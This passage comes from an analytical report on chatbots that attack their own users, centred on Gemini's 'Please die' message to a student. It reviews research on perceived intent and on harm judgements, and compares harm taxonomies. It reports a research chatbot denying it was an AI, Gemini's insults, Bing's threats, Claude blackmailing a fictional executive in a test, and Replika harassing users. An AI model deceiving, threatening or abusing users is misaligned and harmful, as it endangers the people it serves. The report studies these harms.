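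This does not prove that they still believed Day had desires. People say that a car doesn't want to start without believing that cars have desires, and 13 of the 22 participants referred to Day only as "it". The group was also small and mostly young, and there was no comparison group. The researchers had instructed Day to pose as human, and it denied being an AI when one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza.

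### The Gemini message, phrase by phrase

Several features of the message to Reddy, which CBS News published in full, could make a reader see intent behind it. Only the sudden change of tone resembles anything that has led people to perceive more of a mind in controlled experiments. The evidence for direct address is weaker and comes from surveys and interviews. What follows about the other features is largely conjecture.

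The attack interrupted ordinary homework help without warning. The experiments with gadgets and robots suggest that such a sudden change of tone would make Gemini seem more like an independent agent, and Day's sudden topic changes had a similar effect on its users. But nobody has compared the same abusive message with and without polite help before it.

**"This is for you."** The message has 60 words, and 11 of them are "you". Reddy's sister, Sumedha, told CBS News that she had never come across anything "quite this malicious and seemingly directed to the reader". In *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2023) surveyed 80 smartphone users about automated messages they disliked and studied 11 of them in more depth. They found that messages written as if an agent were addressing the user could seem pushy, passive-aggressive or invasive. The complaints were mostly about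 things like app notifications that tried to make users feel guilty, and the study didn't measure whether users thought the app meant what it said.

The words "human" and "You and only you" seem to rule out the reassuring explanation that the message was generic. "Human" also implies that the speaker is not human. Yet the message contains no facts about Reddy and would fit any Gemini user. Bing's threat to von Hagen included accurate personal details, which are better evidence that a message is directed at a particular person, though a reader in shock may not notice the difference.

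The message contains eight clauses with "you are", and the insults grow from a waste of time to "a stain on the universe". They build like a speech reaching its climax, so they look as if somebody wrote them to hurt. A language model can produce the same pattern because each repetition makes another more likely to follow. Day's users reacted to repetition in opposite ways, but in their case subjects recurred over several weeks, rather than a phrase within one message.

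People use "a burden on society", and phrases like "a waste of time and resources", in arguments about the cost of caring for the old. The conversation was about older adults, so the insult seems loosely connected to it even though it didn't answer Reddy's question. Words about ageing may have made related words more likely, including cruel ones, but a reader could take the connection as a sign that Gemini had been following along and forming an opinion.

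Yun and colleagues list first-person pronouns among the features that lead users to perceive agency. The message containing "Please die. Please." never uses "I" or "me", but "please" still suggests a speaker, because a request normally comes from someone who wants something. Repeating the word makes the wish seem stronger. If readers perceived intent in this message, removing "I" from a chatbot's replies would not be enough to prevent that perception.

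The features might also matter more in combination than separately. "You and only you" would be a compliment in another message, and a sudden change of subject would be a minor fault if the new subject were harmless. Researchers could test this by removing one feature at a time and asking a separate group of readers about each version.

### Which readers are more likely to see intent

Age, illness and distraction affect how readily people see purpose in the world. Waytz cites studies in which young children and people with Alzheimer's disease tended to say that rocks, trees and the sun exist for a reason. Healthy adults did something similar when another task took up their attention. A reader busy with homework might therefore be slightly more prone to see intent in a message, at least at first. But these studies were about the natural world, and thinking that the sun exists to nurture life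 is very different from thinking that a chatbot is cruel.

Epley, Waytz and colleagues (2008) found that lonelier people were more likely to attribute human qualities to pets they knew well. Live Science's *The Real Reason We Dress Pets Like People* also describes loneliness as a driver of anthropomorphism, and mentions an experiment in which Waytz told participants that psychological tests had predicted a bleak social future for them. A lonely person is presumably looking for a friendly mind, so they might be slower than others to see a chatbot as malicious, and if they did, they would also lose a companion.

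Waytz describes a study in which participants watched one dog that moved predictably and another that didn't. Those who generally wanted more control over their lives saw more human qualities in both dogs.

Roose and O'Brien found that technical knowledge offers less protection than one might expect. One of Day's users paid close attention to how it drew on earlier messages, and said this was why he never felt out of control. Yet he was startled when he tried to drop a subject and Day replied, "Come on, that's it? I'm invested now..." Another participant thought the mechanism didn't matter, since nobody needs to understand a vacuum cleaner to use one.

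Attachment to a chatbot could change how a user reads a hostile reply. One of Day's users stopped teasing it because he felt he was being mean to someone. Another, who thought she had hurt its feelings, said, "I need to make up for it." Someone who feels responsible for a chatbot's feelings might take an insult from it as deserved, or as retaliation. The people most attached may also be vulnerable in other ways. In a study of adolescents that Yun and colleagues cite, existing mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, though dependence did not predict worse mental health.

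People who see the same amount of mind in a machine may not be equally disturbed by it. Grundke and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments, with 391 and 617 participants, in which people read about a robot either with or without complex human-like mental abilities. The more someone disliked robots, the more they preferred the one without these abilities. None of this research involved hostile messages, so it can help identify which readers to study but cannot predict how strongly they would react.

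### Intent or shock

Readers may attribute no intent at all and simply be shocked by the words. "Please die" is awful to read unexpectedly, whatever its source, and people jump at a scream in a film without thinking the film means them harm. If so, "it attacked me" is a figure of speech that reporters and researchers have taken too literally.

Sumedha Reddy's comments to CBS News are consistent with both accounts. She called the message malicious, but also said "something slipped through the cracks", which is how people talk about a fault. How long Vidhay Reddy was distressed doesn't show which account is right either. A startle passes in seconds, but someone can brood for a day over a sentence nobody meant, particularly if it touches on a fear about their own worth.

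Waytz and colleagues considered the objection that people who say a gadget has a mind of its own are using a metaphor. In their third experiment, they repeated the gadget study while scanning participants' brains. *Object Thinking* reports that unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, part of a network involved in thinking about minds. The researchers took this as evidence that participants really were attributing minds to the gadgets. The inference is weak, because that region is also active in many other kinds of thinking, including judgements about how much something is worth.

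Measuring heart rate and sweating would not show which of the two accounts is right, since both predict a rise. Asking readers whether the chatbot meant to hurt them is better, but their answer may depend on the timing of the question. Someone might feel for a few seconds that it did and then dismiss the idea as silly, as participants in the early computer experiments dismissed the idea of being polite to a machine. A more useful test would combine several measurements for which the accounts predict different results.

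| Measurement | If the words alone shocked the reader | If the reader perceived intent |
|---|---|---|
| A quick yes-or-no answer, seconds after the message, on whether the sender meant harm | Mostly "no" | Often "yes", even if the reader later changes their mind |
| Fear when researchers say that a display fault inserted a line from a film script | About the same as for a chatbot's reply | Lower than for a chatbot's reply |
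| What the reader expects from the chatbot next | An ordinary answer or another random fault | More hostility towards the same person |

The film-script comparison is the most direct because the words stay the same, but readers know the sender didn't mean them. Researchers would have to give the explanation before showing the message. Otherwise, they would be measuring readers' relief at learning that the message wasn't meant. They would also need a milder insult than Gemini's to get ethics approval.

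Asking people what they expect to happen next follows from Dennett's account, in which seeing intent in a thing means expecting it to act on its goals. The question is also practical, because researchers could ask it of people who have just reported a real hostile message without requiring them to say they believe a chatbot has a mind.

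## Why harm that seems intended is felt and judged as worse

A hostile message may do more harm if the reader thinks it was meant to hurt. Being tripped on purpose often feels worse than being tripped by accident, even if the bruises are identical. Psychologists have tested this idea with electric shocks, imaginary water shortages and short stories about crimes. In nearly all of these experiments, the harm was attributed to a person, so the results may not apply to chatbots.

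### Shocks that a partner chose

Gray and Wegner (2008), in *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, gave people identical electric shocks but varied whether someone seemed to want them to suffer. Each participant met a partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, then sat in a separate room. On each trial, a screen showed two tasks, and the partner supposedly picked one for the participant. On some trials, the choice was between comparing musical tones and receiving a shock to the wrist, then rating its discomfort on a 7-point scale.

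In the intentional condition, the partner picked the shock. In the unintentional condition, the partner picked the tones, but participants knew that the computer would give them the shock instead, without the partner's knowledge. Participants in both conditions saw the partner's choice and the actual task in advance, so the shocks surprised neither group. The researchers adjusted the voltage for each person beforehand.

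The two groups gave similar ratings during practice, when a computer delivered the shocks and nobody had chosen them. Once the partner was involved, ratings averaged 3.62 for intended shocks and 3.00 for unintended ones. The analysis covered only 43 people, and the published statistics are compatible with a true gap between almost zero and about 1.2 points.

People usually get used to repeated pain. Ratings of the unintended shocks fell steadily over the session, but ratings of the intended shocks did not, which seems to explain much of the gap between them. If hostile messages have a similar effect, a user might get used to insults that look like glitches but not to insults that look deliberate.

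### Malice or missing kindness

The partner in the unintentional condition had tried to spare the participant, so the lower ratings could reflect comfort from that kindness as much as the absence of malice. Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2015), in *Social redistribution of pain and money*, used a more neutral comparison. They divided 24 shocks between two people who never met. Sometimes a computer picked the split at random, and sometimes the other person had actually chosen it.

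The 25 people who received the shocks rated six shocks about 0.6 of a point milder, on a 10-point scale, when the other person had volunteered to take the remaining 18. But when the other person had left them with 18 shocks, they rated the pain almost the same as when the computer had assigned them 18. Story and colleagues call this a "kindness effect" without a "meanness effect". They suggest that the ratings may have levelled off by 18 shocks, so selfishness could have raised them only slightly. Gray later studied kindness too, and Medical Xpress (2012) quotes his conclusion that harm should hurt less when we think well of whoever caused it.

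*Hide your Pain*, by Karos, Meulders and colleagues, provides better evidence that malice makes pain worse. Thirty-two women each received ten shocks from one supposed participant and ten from another. The first could have given as few as one but chose the maximum of ten, while the second had to give at least ten and gave no more. The women rated the first person's shocks as more intense (6.18 against 5.71 out of 10) and more unpleasant (5.46 against 4.81). However, the first person also acted coldly and the second showed concern, so the choice of shocks may not explain the whole difference. An earlier study by the same group had found no effect on intensity.

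The women reported more pain with the person who seemed to want to hurt them but showed less of it on their faces, so an observer judging by their expressions would have thought that person caused them less pain. When they could give shocks in return, they chose an average of 8.5 for that person and 3.8 for the other.

The effect of intent on pain is probably real but modest, at roughly half a point on these scales, and part of it may come from kindness reducing pain. With chatbots, the usual alternative to a malicious message is a malfunction, which involves no kindness, so the gap between messages that seem intended and messages that seem accidental might be smaller than the one Gray and Wegner found.

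### Estimating other people's losses

People who only hear about a harm also tend to judge it as worse when it seems intended. In one experiment in Ames and Fiske's *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment reduced his employees' pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had done it on purpose to make the employees work harder. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* reports that the second group rated the harm to employees 39% higher, though the loss of pay was the same.

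Employees might reasonably find a deliberate pay cut more upsetting, so that difference is not necessarily an error. Another experiment removed this ambiguity by asking people to estimate a total that had a correct answer. Fifty-five people read about a town's water shortage and briefly saw a list of the costs, such as $600 for lost crops. The costs came to $2,862. People who thought nobody had intended the shortage estimated $2,753 on average, while those who thought a man had diverted the water on purpose estimated $5,120.

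Accounts of the comparison group differ. Scientific American describes an accidental diversion, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* describes a drought. If it was a drought, some of the overestimate could come from having someone to blame, whether or not they intended the harm.

According to the Association for Psychological Science, the bias persisted even when people could earn money for accuracy, and when they had a separate space for punitive damages and so didn't need to inflate the costs to express disapproval. Ames and Fiske attribute the bias to a wish to blame the person responsible, which leads people to exaggerate the damage to build a case. In their analysis, this wish accounted for the whole effect of intent. They later developed more direct ways to measure the wish to blame in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*.

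Good intentions can reduce estimates of harm too. In an experiment from *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, people rated the harm 4.49 on average when the person responsible had bad intentions, 2.32 when the intentions were good and 2.99 in a control condition. Bad intent shifted these judgements more than good intent did, the reverse of what Story and colleagues found for pain.

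### Judges, attorneys and laypeople

Judges have a professional duty to separate damage from blame. Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, compared 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 laypeople from Colombia and Argentina. Participants read 24 stories about property damage, injury or death and rated the severity of each harm from 1 to 9. The harm was deliberate in half the stories and accidental in the other half. The researchers swapped the deliberate and accidental versions between participants so that the harms matched overall.

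All three groups rated intentional harms as more severe. The paper gives the size of this effect as an eta squared of 0.51. It describes the measure as "generalized" eta squared, but the published test result (*F* = 170.37, with 163 degrees of freedom for error) shows that it is partial eta squared:

170.37 / (170.37 + 163) = 0.51

Partial eta squared compares the variation due to intent with the variation left unexplained, after setting aside other factors such as some people's habit of rating everything high. A value of 0.51 is a large effect and means the two amounts are about equal. The average increase in severity ratings for intentional harms was roughly as large as one standard deviation of the increases from person to person. If those increases followed a bell curve, about five in six people rated the intentional harms as more severe on average. The value doesn't mean that intentional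 harms scored 51% higher or that intent explained half of all the differences in the ratings.

Judges gave lower ratings than laypeople overall because they rated accidental harms lower. The two groups' ratings of intentional harms did not differ detectably. The intentional and accidental harms were matched, so an unbiased rater should have rated them equally. The gap between the two was wider in the judges' ratings than in the laypeople's, although Baez and colleagues describe the judges as less biased about accidental harm.

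Half of the participants read gruesome descriptions of the harm and half read plain ones. The gruesome wording made laypeople judge the acts as morally worse, but it had no detectable effect on anyone's ratings of severity. Apparent intent may therefore distort an assessment of a hostile message more than lurid language does. However, a story about a violent act is very different from a message whose language is itself the attack.

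### Less outrage at algorithms

If the wish to blame someone inflates judgements of harm, the effect should be weaker when the culprit is a machine that people consider blameless. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of reactions to unfair hiring. In the second, 770 Americans read about a company that hired almost no women because its first screener, either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm, gave them low ratings. Participants answered on scales from 0 to 100.

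| Rating | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral outrage at the discrimination | 73.4 | 61.1 |
| Prejudiced motive | 74.7 | 59.4 |
| Intention not to hire women | 74.8 | 54.1 |

The algorithm provoked less outrage than the human, and differences in perceived motive statistically accounted for the gap. But participants still rated both their outrage at the algorithm and its intent above the middle of the scale on average. The first 240 participants had shown no significant difference in outrage, so Bigman and colleagues recruited more. In a separate study, people who learned of the discrimination were about equally outraged at the company whether it had used a human or an algorithm.

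Two of the other studies changed how the algorithm appeared. People were about as outraged at the algorithm as at a human (5.83 against 5.85 out of 7) when its programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, but less outraged (4.96) when the company was known for treating women well. This supports the idea that motive matters, although people may have been angry at the sexist company itself.

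The other study is more relevant to chatbots because the researchers changed the machine's apparent motive without mentioning its makers. Some people read that the algorithm formed its own tastes and opinions, "just like a human being", and others read that it was a tool for calculation. The humanlike description raised the rating for prejudiced motive from 46 to 60, but outrage stayed at 52. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people also trust and forgive humanlike machines more, which may have cancelled out the effect of the motive.

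People may not always see less malice in an algorithm. In four studies with 1,252 participants, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) found that people attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a human for the same act. The conference abstract doesn't explain why the result reversed.

All of these participants were judging harm to somebody else, and outrage is a different reaction from hurt. A woman rejected by the algorithm might be less angry at it than she would be at a biased manager, yet just as upset about not getting the job. More recently, Chen and colleagues' companion video changed how people saw language models, but the researchers didn't measure whether a model's insults then hurt more.

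### The argument in premises

The case for treating hostile output as especially harmful has three premises and a conclusion:

1. **Social response.** People react to hostile words from a chatbot in some of the ways they react to hostile words from a person.
2. **Perceived intent.** Some of them also get the impression that the chatbot means to hurt them.
3. **Amplified harm.** Harm that seems intended hurts more than the same harm when it seems accidental.
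4. **Conclusion.** Hostile output therefore does more harm to readers who perceive intent in it than the same words would if they seemed accidental.

The conclusion doesn't imply that an insult from a chatbot is worse than the same insult from a person, and it doesn't apply to readers who see the chatbot's insult as only a malfunction.

| Premise | Evidence from machines | Evidence borrowed from people |
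|---|---|---|
| Social response | Tested, with mixed results. Robots and programs made people feel excluded, but politeness to a desktop computer did not replicate. | The social rules themselves |
| Perceived intent | Partly tested. Unpredictable gadgets and robots seemed to have more of a mind, but they weren't hostile. | The tendency to suspect a person behind bad luck |
| Amplified harm | Indirect. A more humanlike algorithm seemed more prejudiced without causing more outrage. | The experiments with shocks, money and crime stories |

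The third premise is the weakest because it applies a result about people who mean harm to machines that only seem to. Zadro and colleagues' Cyberball experiments give a reason to doubt it, because exclusion hurt about as much when players knew that the others were only following instructions. Some social injuries, possibly including being told "Please die," may hurt about as much whether or not anyone intends them.

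Whether the premise carries over to machines also depends on why intended pain hurts more. Karos and colleagues mention two possible reasons, that it seems more threatening and that it seems unjust. If the reason is threat, the effect should depend on what the recipient thinks the machine could do next, so it would be stronger for an agent with access to someone's email than for a chatbot that can only write. If the reason is injustice, people's lower outrage at algorithms suggests that the effect would be weaker for machines in general. Gray and Wegner's explanation, that an intended harm communicates malice, seems to fit hostile text best, because a message can convey malice even if it does nothing else.

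Intent could matter more for words than for shocks, because an insult hurts through its meaning, while a shock stimulates the nerves whatever anyone meant by it. A reader who became convinced that nobody meant the insult might lose much of the reason to be hurt, but might still feel the fear or disgust that the words had already caused.

### Extra suffering and biased judgement

Perceived intent can raise a harm score by making the recipient suffer more or by leading the assessor to overestimate the suffering. An assessor should count the extra suffering and correct for the overestimate.

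Gray and Wegner's participants rated their own discomfort, so if a chosen shock felt worse to them, it was worse, even at the same voltage. Ames and Fiske's participants added up other people's losses, and the town had lost $2,862 whatever anyone thought of the man who diverted the water. The ratings in the study of judges are harder to classify. Baez and colleagues point out that deliberate harm may cause a victim additional distress, so part of the higher rating could be accurate, though that explanation works better for injuries than for deaths.

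Recipients' reports can also be biased. In an experiment reported in *Model-based representational similarity analysis of blood-oxygen-level-dependent fMRI captures threat learning*, participants remembered more shocks from a partner's intentional choices than from unintentional ones, whether or not the picture representing the choice was paired with shocks. The result was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that an assessor should trust recipients more about how they felt than about how often something happened, and should check the number of hostile messages against the saved conversation.

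A made-up example shows how to separate the extra suffering caused by apparent intent from assessors' bias. Suppose one group of recipients sees a hostile message that appears deliberate, and another sees the same words with a convincing explanation that a fault produced them. The first group rates its distress at 6 out of 10 and the second at 5. Assessors estimate the two groups' distress on the same scale at 8 and 5. The one-point difference between the recipients' ratings is extra suffering and belongs in the score. The assessors' estimates differ by three points, so two of those points are bias.

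An assessor who has the recipient's own rating of the harm should not raise it to account for how malicious the message sounds. The rating already includes the effect of the apparent malice, so raising it would count that effect twice.

Assessors can also err in the other direction and dismiss a message because a machine wrote it. In one of Bigman and colleagues' studies, 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies were less outraged by discrimination by an algorithm than by a human (6.16 against 6.60 out of 7). The gap was widest among those who said they knew the most about AI. People who test chatbots for a living tend to know a lot about AI, so they may be especially likely to underestimate how much a message will upset someone who doesn't.

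## How harm taxonomies classify a threat from a machine

Developers and researchers have to decide what kind of harm a hostile message is before they can score it. They do this with harm taxonomies, which are lists of the kinds of harm AI can cause. Developers write test questions and build filters for the listed categories, so a harm without a category can easily go untested and uncounted. Gemini's message to Reddy fits somewhere in most of the widely used taxonomies, but often awkwardly, because many of their categories assume that the user asked the chatbot for something harmful, and Reddy had asked about grandparents.

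### AILuminate

AILuminate is a benchmark, or standard test, that the industry consortium MLCommons uses to compare the safety of chatbots. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025) defines the benchmark's 12 hazard categories, which include violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. In several categories, a reply is unacceptable if it would "enable, encourage, or endorse" one of the listed acts.

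The best match for Gemini's message is the suicide and self-harm category, because "Please die" encourages the reader to die. The insults before it are harder to place. The hate category covers only replies that demean people for sensitive personal characteristics. Demeaning them on any other basis, such as their profession or politics, is explicitly acceptable. Gemini called Reddy "a stain on the universe" without mentioning a sensitive characteristic, so that line would probably be acceptable on its own.

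The policy lists threats and intimidation as examples of nonviolent crimes. A reply that coached a user in frightening a former partner would clearly break the rule. Bing's message to von Hagen is a less clear case, because the chatbot was making a threat itself, not helping someone else make one. An annotator might still mark it as a violation because threatening people amounts to endorsing threats. But under the guidance, annotators must apply the policy strictly and ignore their own views, and the policy doesn't mention a chatbot that commits the act itself.

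The choice of test questions leaves a bigger gap. MLCommons has 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half for the official test, with 1,000 per category in each half. They imitate malicious or vulnerable users who ask for hazardous material, openly or with a simple cover story. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) describes the aim as measuring replies that might lead such users to harm themselves or others. The user can therefore be the victim, but only after asking for hazardous material. Reddy's homework question would not belong in this set, and a chatbot could earn the top grade without anyone checking how often it attacks people who ask ordinary questions.

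MLCommons says the benchmark also tests only one prompt and one reply at a time, and leaves out hazards that need a longer conversation. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes the same limits for version 1.1. Bing made its threats in conversations where earlier messages mattered, so such a test would be unlikely to reproduce them.

One rule does depend on who is speaking. Characters in a story may say things that the chatbot may not say in its own voice, so a fictional bank robber can urge an accomplice on. That rule would allow ChatGPT's line about keying a car, which it wrote for a man in a parking dispute, but would not excuse the same line addressed to a user.

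### Moderation labels

OpenAI's free moderation service for developers gives a text a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, representing its confidence that the text belongs in that category. The "harassment/threatening" category covers harassment that also includes violence or serious harm towards "any target". This wording is broader than AILuminate's because "any target" can include the person reading the message.

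Gemini's message would plausibly count as harassment, threatening harassment, and "self-harm/instructions", which covers encouragement to self-harm as well as practical advice. Bing's threat to damage von Hagen's reputation is also harassment, but it is "threatening" only if exposure counts as serious harm, a term the category leaves undefined.

The service can score the user's words and the model's reply separately, so a developer can tell which one triggered a flag. It has no label for who the reply is aimed at, so a villain's line in a story, a summary of a menacing letter and a direct threat to the user could all receive the same label. OpenAI warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, and advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies.

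If a reply appears on the screen as the model produces it, the scores arrive only after the reply is complete, so a user could read a threat before the developer's software has any score to act on.

The two specific labels that fit Gemini's message best are also those the service recognised least accurately. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives each category a score, with a maximum of 1, that combines the share of flagged texts that belong in the category with the share of texts belonging there that get flagged. Threatening harassment scored 0.637, the lowest of the 13 categories, and self-harm instructions came next at 0.673. Ordinary harassment scored 0.832 and sexual content 0.950. The measure tends to be lower for rarer kinds of text, so the test set may explain some of the gap, and the figures date from September 2024. Still, a developer who relied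 only on the narrower labels would probably miss more such messages than a developer who also checked for general harassment.

Microsoft's *harm categories*, a similar list for its moderation service, includes "bullying and intimidation" under both violence and self-harm. A text can have several labels, so Gemini's message could receive both. The definition of violence mentions physical actions "intended to hurt", but this refers to the intention behind the action in the text, so the label doesn't depend on whether the writer meant anything.

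### Government, academic and incident schemes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists 12 risks in its Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024. One is "dangerous, violent, or hateful content", which includes threatening content and recommendations to self-harm. Gemini's message fits that description, but NIST frames the risk as AI making such content easier to produce and access. This framing fits the case of a person who uses AI to write threats better than the case of a person who receives a threat without asking for one.

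Another NIST category, "human-AI configuration", covers interactions between a system and its user, including emotional entanglement and "inappropriately anthropomorphizing" the system. Reddy's fear might belong here, but only as his mistake about what Gemini was. The category doesn't obviously allow for the message being harmful and his reaction being normal.

The AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2024, comes closer. It sorts risks from dozens of earlier frameworks, and one of its subdomains covers users' exposure to toxic content, meaning abusive or unsafe material from AI. It also classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release. Gemini's message would be toxic content that an AI caused unintentionally after release. "Intentional"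 here means that the outcome was expected in the pursuit of a goal, so an assessor could classify Claude's blackmail of a fictional executive as intentional without deciding whether Claude has a mind. But the repository classifies risks described in documents, and using it for single messages would stretch its purpose.

Incident schemes classify events that have already happened. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) separates tangible harm, such as injury or damage to property, from intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly. Its scheme requires an AI system, someone or something harmed, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. It doesn't matter whether the victim had asked for anything. Reddy's fear would be intangible. His racing heart and lost sleep are closer to the border between the two categories, since a doctor could have measured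 both, although nobody did.

| Taxonomy | Likeliest place for Gemini's message | Room for a system that attacks its own user |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Suicide and self-harm | Not explicit; the category that names threats concerns helping or encouraging them |
| OpenAI moderation labels | Harassment, threatening harassment, self-harm instructions | Yes, under "any target", but the label doesn't record who the target was |
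| NIST profile | Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Not explicit; the wording concerns production and access |
| MIT repository | Exposure to toxic content, caused by AI | Yes, as a user exposed to the content |
| Hoffmann and Frase's scheme | Intangible harm | Yes, as the person harmed |

The incident scheme can cover Reddy's case because it starts with a victim. The benchmark and the moderation labels start with a piece of text, so they are practical to apply to millions of messages but leave out most of what distinguished his case.

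### Rules made for human speakers

Some of these categories resemble the rules of social networks, where moderators deal with messages that people write to or about one another. OpenAI's tests of its moderation model show the connection, since they compared the model with an older tool on tweets, Reddit comments, posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront and a collection of toxic online comments. The model's training data was broader and included examples from real use of OpenAI's products, so the model draws only partly on messages between people. AILuminate's categories also lean toward human threats, because they treat threats and intimidation as crimes, which people commit.

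When a person posts a threat, a moderator can ask whether they mean it and could carry it out. The answers distinguish a joke between friends from a message that warrants calling the police. With a chatbot, the question of intent may have no answer, and the ability to carry out the threat depends on the software's tools and permissions. A label such as "threatening" was meant to start an inquiry into a person, and it doesn't include a judgement of intent or ability.

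American law on "true threats", which the First Amendment does not protect, shows how a rule works when it depends on the speaker's state of mind. The Supreme Court case *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) concerned Billy Counterman, who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages over about two years to a singer he had never met. One included the words "Die. Don't need you." The singer was frightened, stopped going out alone and cancelled performances. Colorado's courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would see the messages as threats.

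The Supreme Court ruled that to convict, prosecutors must also show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence. A chatbot can't be a defendant, and if it has no awareness, it can't consciously disregard anything. On a simple reading, the ruling seems to imply that a machine can never make a true threat.

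But this reading conflates two questions that Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion separates. Whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it. The speaker's state of mind matters for punishment, because people who feared prison for an innocent misunderstanding might avoid saying lawful things. A chatbot's message could therefore be a threat because of what it conveys to the recipient, even if there is nobody to convict.

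The reason for the extra requirement also applies poorly to machines, because a chatbot does not withhold lawful speech out of fear of prosecution. Its developer might fear prosecution, though, and block crime fiction or summaries of court cases in response. There is therefore still lawful expression to protect, although it isn't the chatbot's.

Prosecutors might instead argue that someone who knew an agent was sending threats and left it running was reckless. *Counterman* doesn't settle this, because it concerned a man's own words, and a court would first have to decide whether an agent's words count as its operator's.

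A taxonomy doesn't punish anyone, so it needs only the part of the law about what a message conveys. If it also required proof of intent, it might exclude every threat from a machine. But what a message conveys depends heavily on context. Counterman's "Die" followed many unwanted messages, including some that suggested he was watching the singer, while Reddy received a single hostile message from a homework tool. The similar wording therefore doesn't show that a court would treat Gemini's message as a threat of violence.

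### Psychological harm that users described

Two research teams have built taxonomies from users' experiences, which gives more weight to the recipient. In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) surveyed 283 people who had experienced mental health difficulties and some negative psychological effect from a chatbot. Nearly all were recruited through an online testing platform. After removing unusable answers, the researchers analysed 290 incidents from 279 people. About 70% of the incidents involved ChatGPT, and in more than half the person had been seeking advice.

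Two of the researchers read about a quarter of the responses and drew up initial categories. Four then refined these, and the whole team agreed on the final list. They checked it in workshops with seven people who also had experience of mental health difficulties. The list covers 19 kinds of AI behaviour, 21 psychological impacts and 15 kinds of context, such as a user's past trauma or whether they were alone.

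The survey gave participants a checklist of behaviours, one of which was "The AI conversational agent threatened me." Bullying and harassment had a separate entry. Neither is a category in the final taxonomy. The closest categories are "being disrespectful", which covers rude or aggressive language, and "providing harmful suggestion", which covers content that implies harm or danger towards the user or others. The paper doesn't report how many people ticked the box for threats, so it is unclear whether hardly anyone did or the researchers put those incidents into broader groups.

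Even without a category for threats, separating behaviour, impact and context is useful. Chandra and colleagues illustrate this with short stories that combine several participants' answers. John and Leah both receive a harmful suggestion from a chatbot. John, restless after a family argument, loses trust in the chatbot. Leah, who has struggled with her body image, is told to restrict her diet, and her condition worsens. In two other stories, a chatbot refuses to help Jane with her cravings for alcohol, and another makes Raj doubt his own senses. Although the behaviours differ, Jane and Raj both feel that the chatbot has ignored who they are.

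The stories are composites, so they illustrate these links but don't measure them. They match Reddy's worry that "Please die" might endanger a more vulnerable reader. In this taxonomy, the behaviour would be the same for Reddy and that reader, but the context and possibly the impact would differ.

About half the incidents interfered with the person's daily life. The effects lasted a few days in 34% of cases and a few weeks in 28%, and about 14% had no lasting effect. These figures don't measure how often chatbots harm people, because the survey included only people who had already been harmed. They do suggest that distress that outlasts the conversation, like Reddy's, also occurs among people who don't talk to reporters.

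The survey also asked whether participants thought the developer had intended the behaviour, but not whether the chatbot itself had seemed to mean it. Asking that would have helped to show whether people who saw intent in the chatbot suffered more.

### Four roles in the Replika study

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies Replika, a companion chatbot that people use as a friend or romantic partner. It draws on posts and screenshots of conversations collected from the main Reddit forum for Replika users, covering March 2017 to March 2023. Software extracted the text from the screenshots and used its position on the screen to separate Replika's words from the user's. This produced 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users.

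Two researchers coded a random sample of 2,000 excerpts by hand, and GPT-4o then labelled the rest. The team identified 10,371 excerpts with harmful behaviour, although the published breakdown into six categories and 13 narrower kinds of behaviour adds up to 10,314.

| Category | Excerpts | Share of harmful excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 3,539 | 34.3% |
| Relational transgression, such as disregard or manipulation | 2,676 | 25.9% |
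| False or misleading information | 1,931 | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 972 | 9.4% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 772 | 7.4% |
| Privacy violations | 424 | 4.1% |

Zhang and colleagues don't count threats separately either. They put threats against humanity under antisocial behaviour, threats of physical harm under physical aggression, and abusive language meant to frighten someone under verbal abuse. Gemini's message resembles two groups of their examples. In one, classed as verbal abuse (658 excerpts), Replika told users things like "You're a failure". In the other, it encouraged or trivialised self-harm (304 excerpts). One user replied, "Did you really just tell me to kill myself".

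The counts describe what people chose to post, so they don't measure how often Replika behaves badly. Some users were also testing it. In one popular forum challenge, they gave it imaginary weapons to see what it would do.

The study's most useful idea for hostile messages is a set of four roles that the AI can play, defined by who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the AI took part.

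| | AI takes part directly | AI takes part indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| AI starts it | Perpetrator: insults or harasses the user | Instigator: introduces a harmful act and encourages the user to do it |
| User starts it | Facilitator: helps with or joins in what the user proposed | Enabler: approves of it or fails to discourage it |

Gemini's message fits two of these roles. Gemini was a perpetrator when it insulted Reddy and an instigator when it asked him to die, because only he could have carried out the request. AILuminate's prompts come from imagined users who already want something hazardous, so they mainly test whether a chatbot will be a facilitator or an enabler. A chatbot could refuse all of those users and still attack a student who hadn't asked for anything hazardous.

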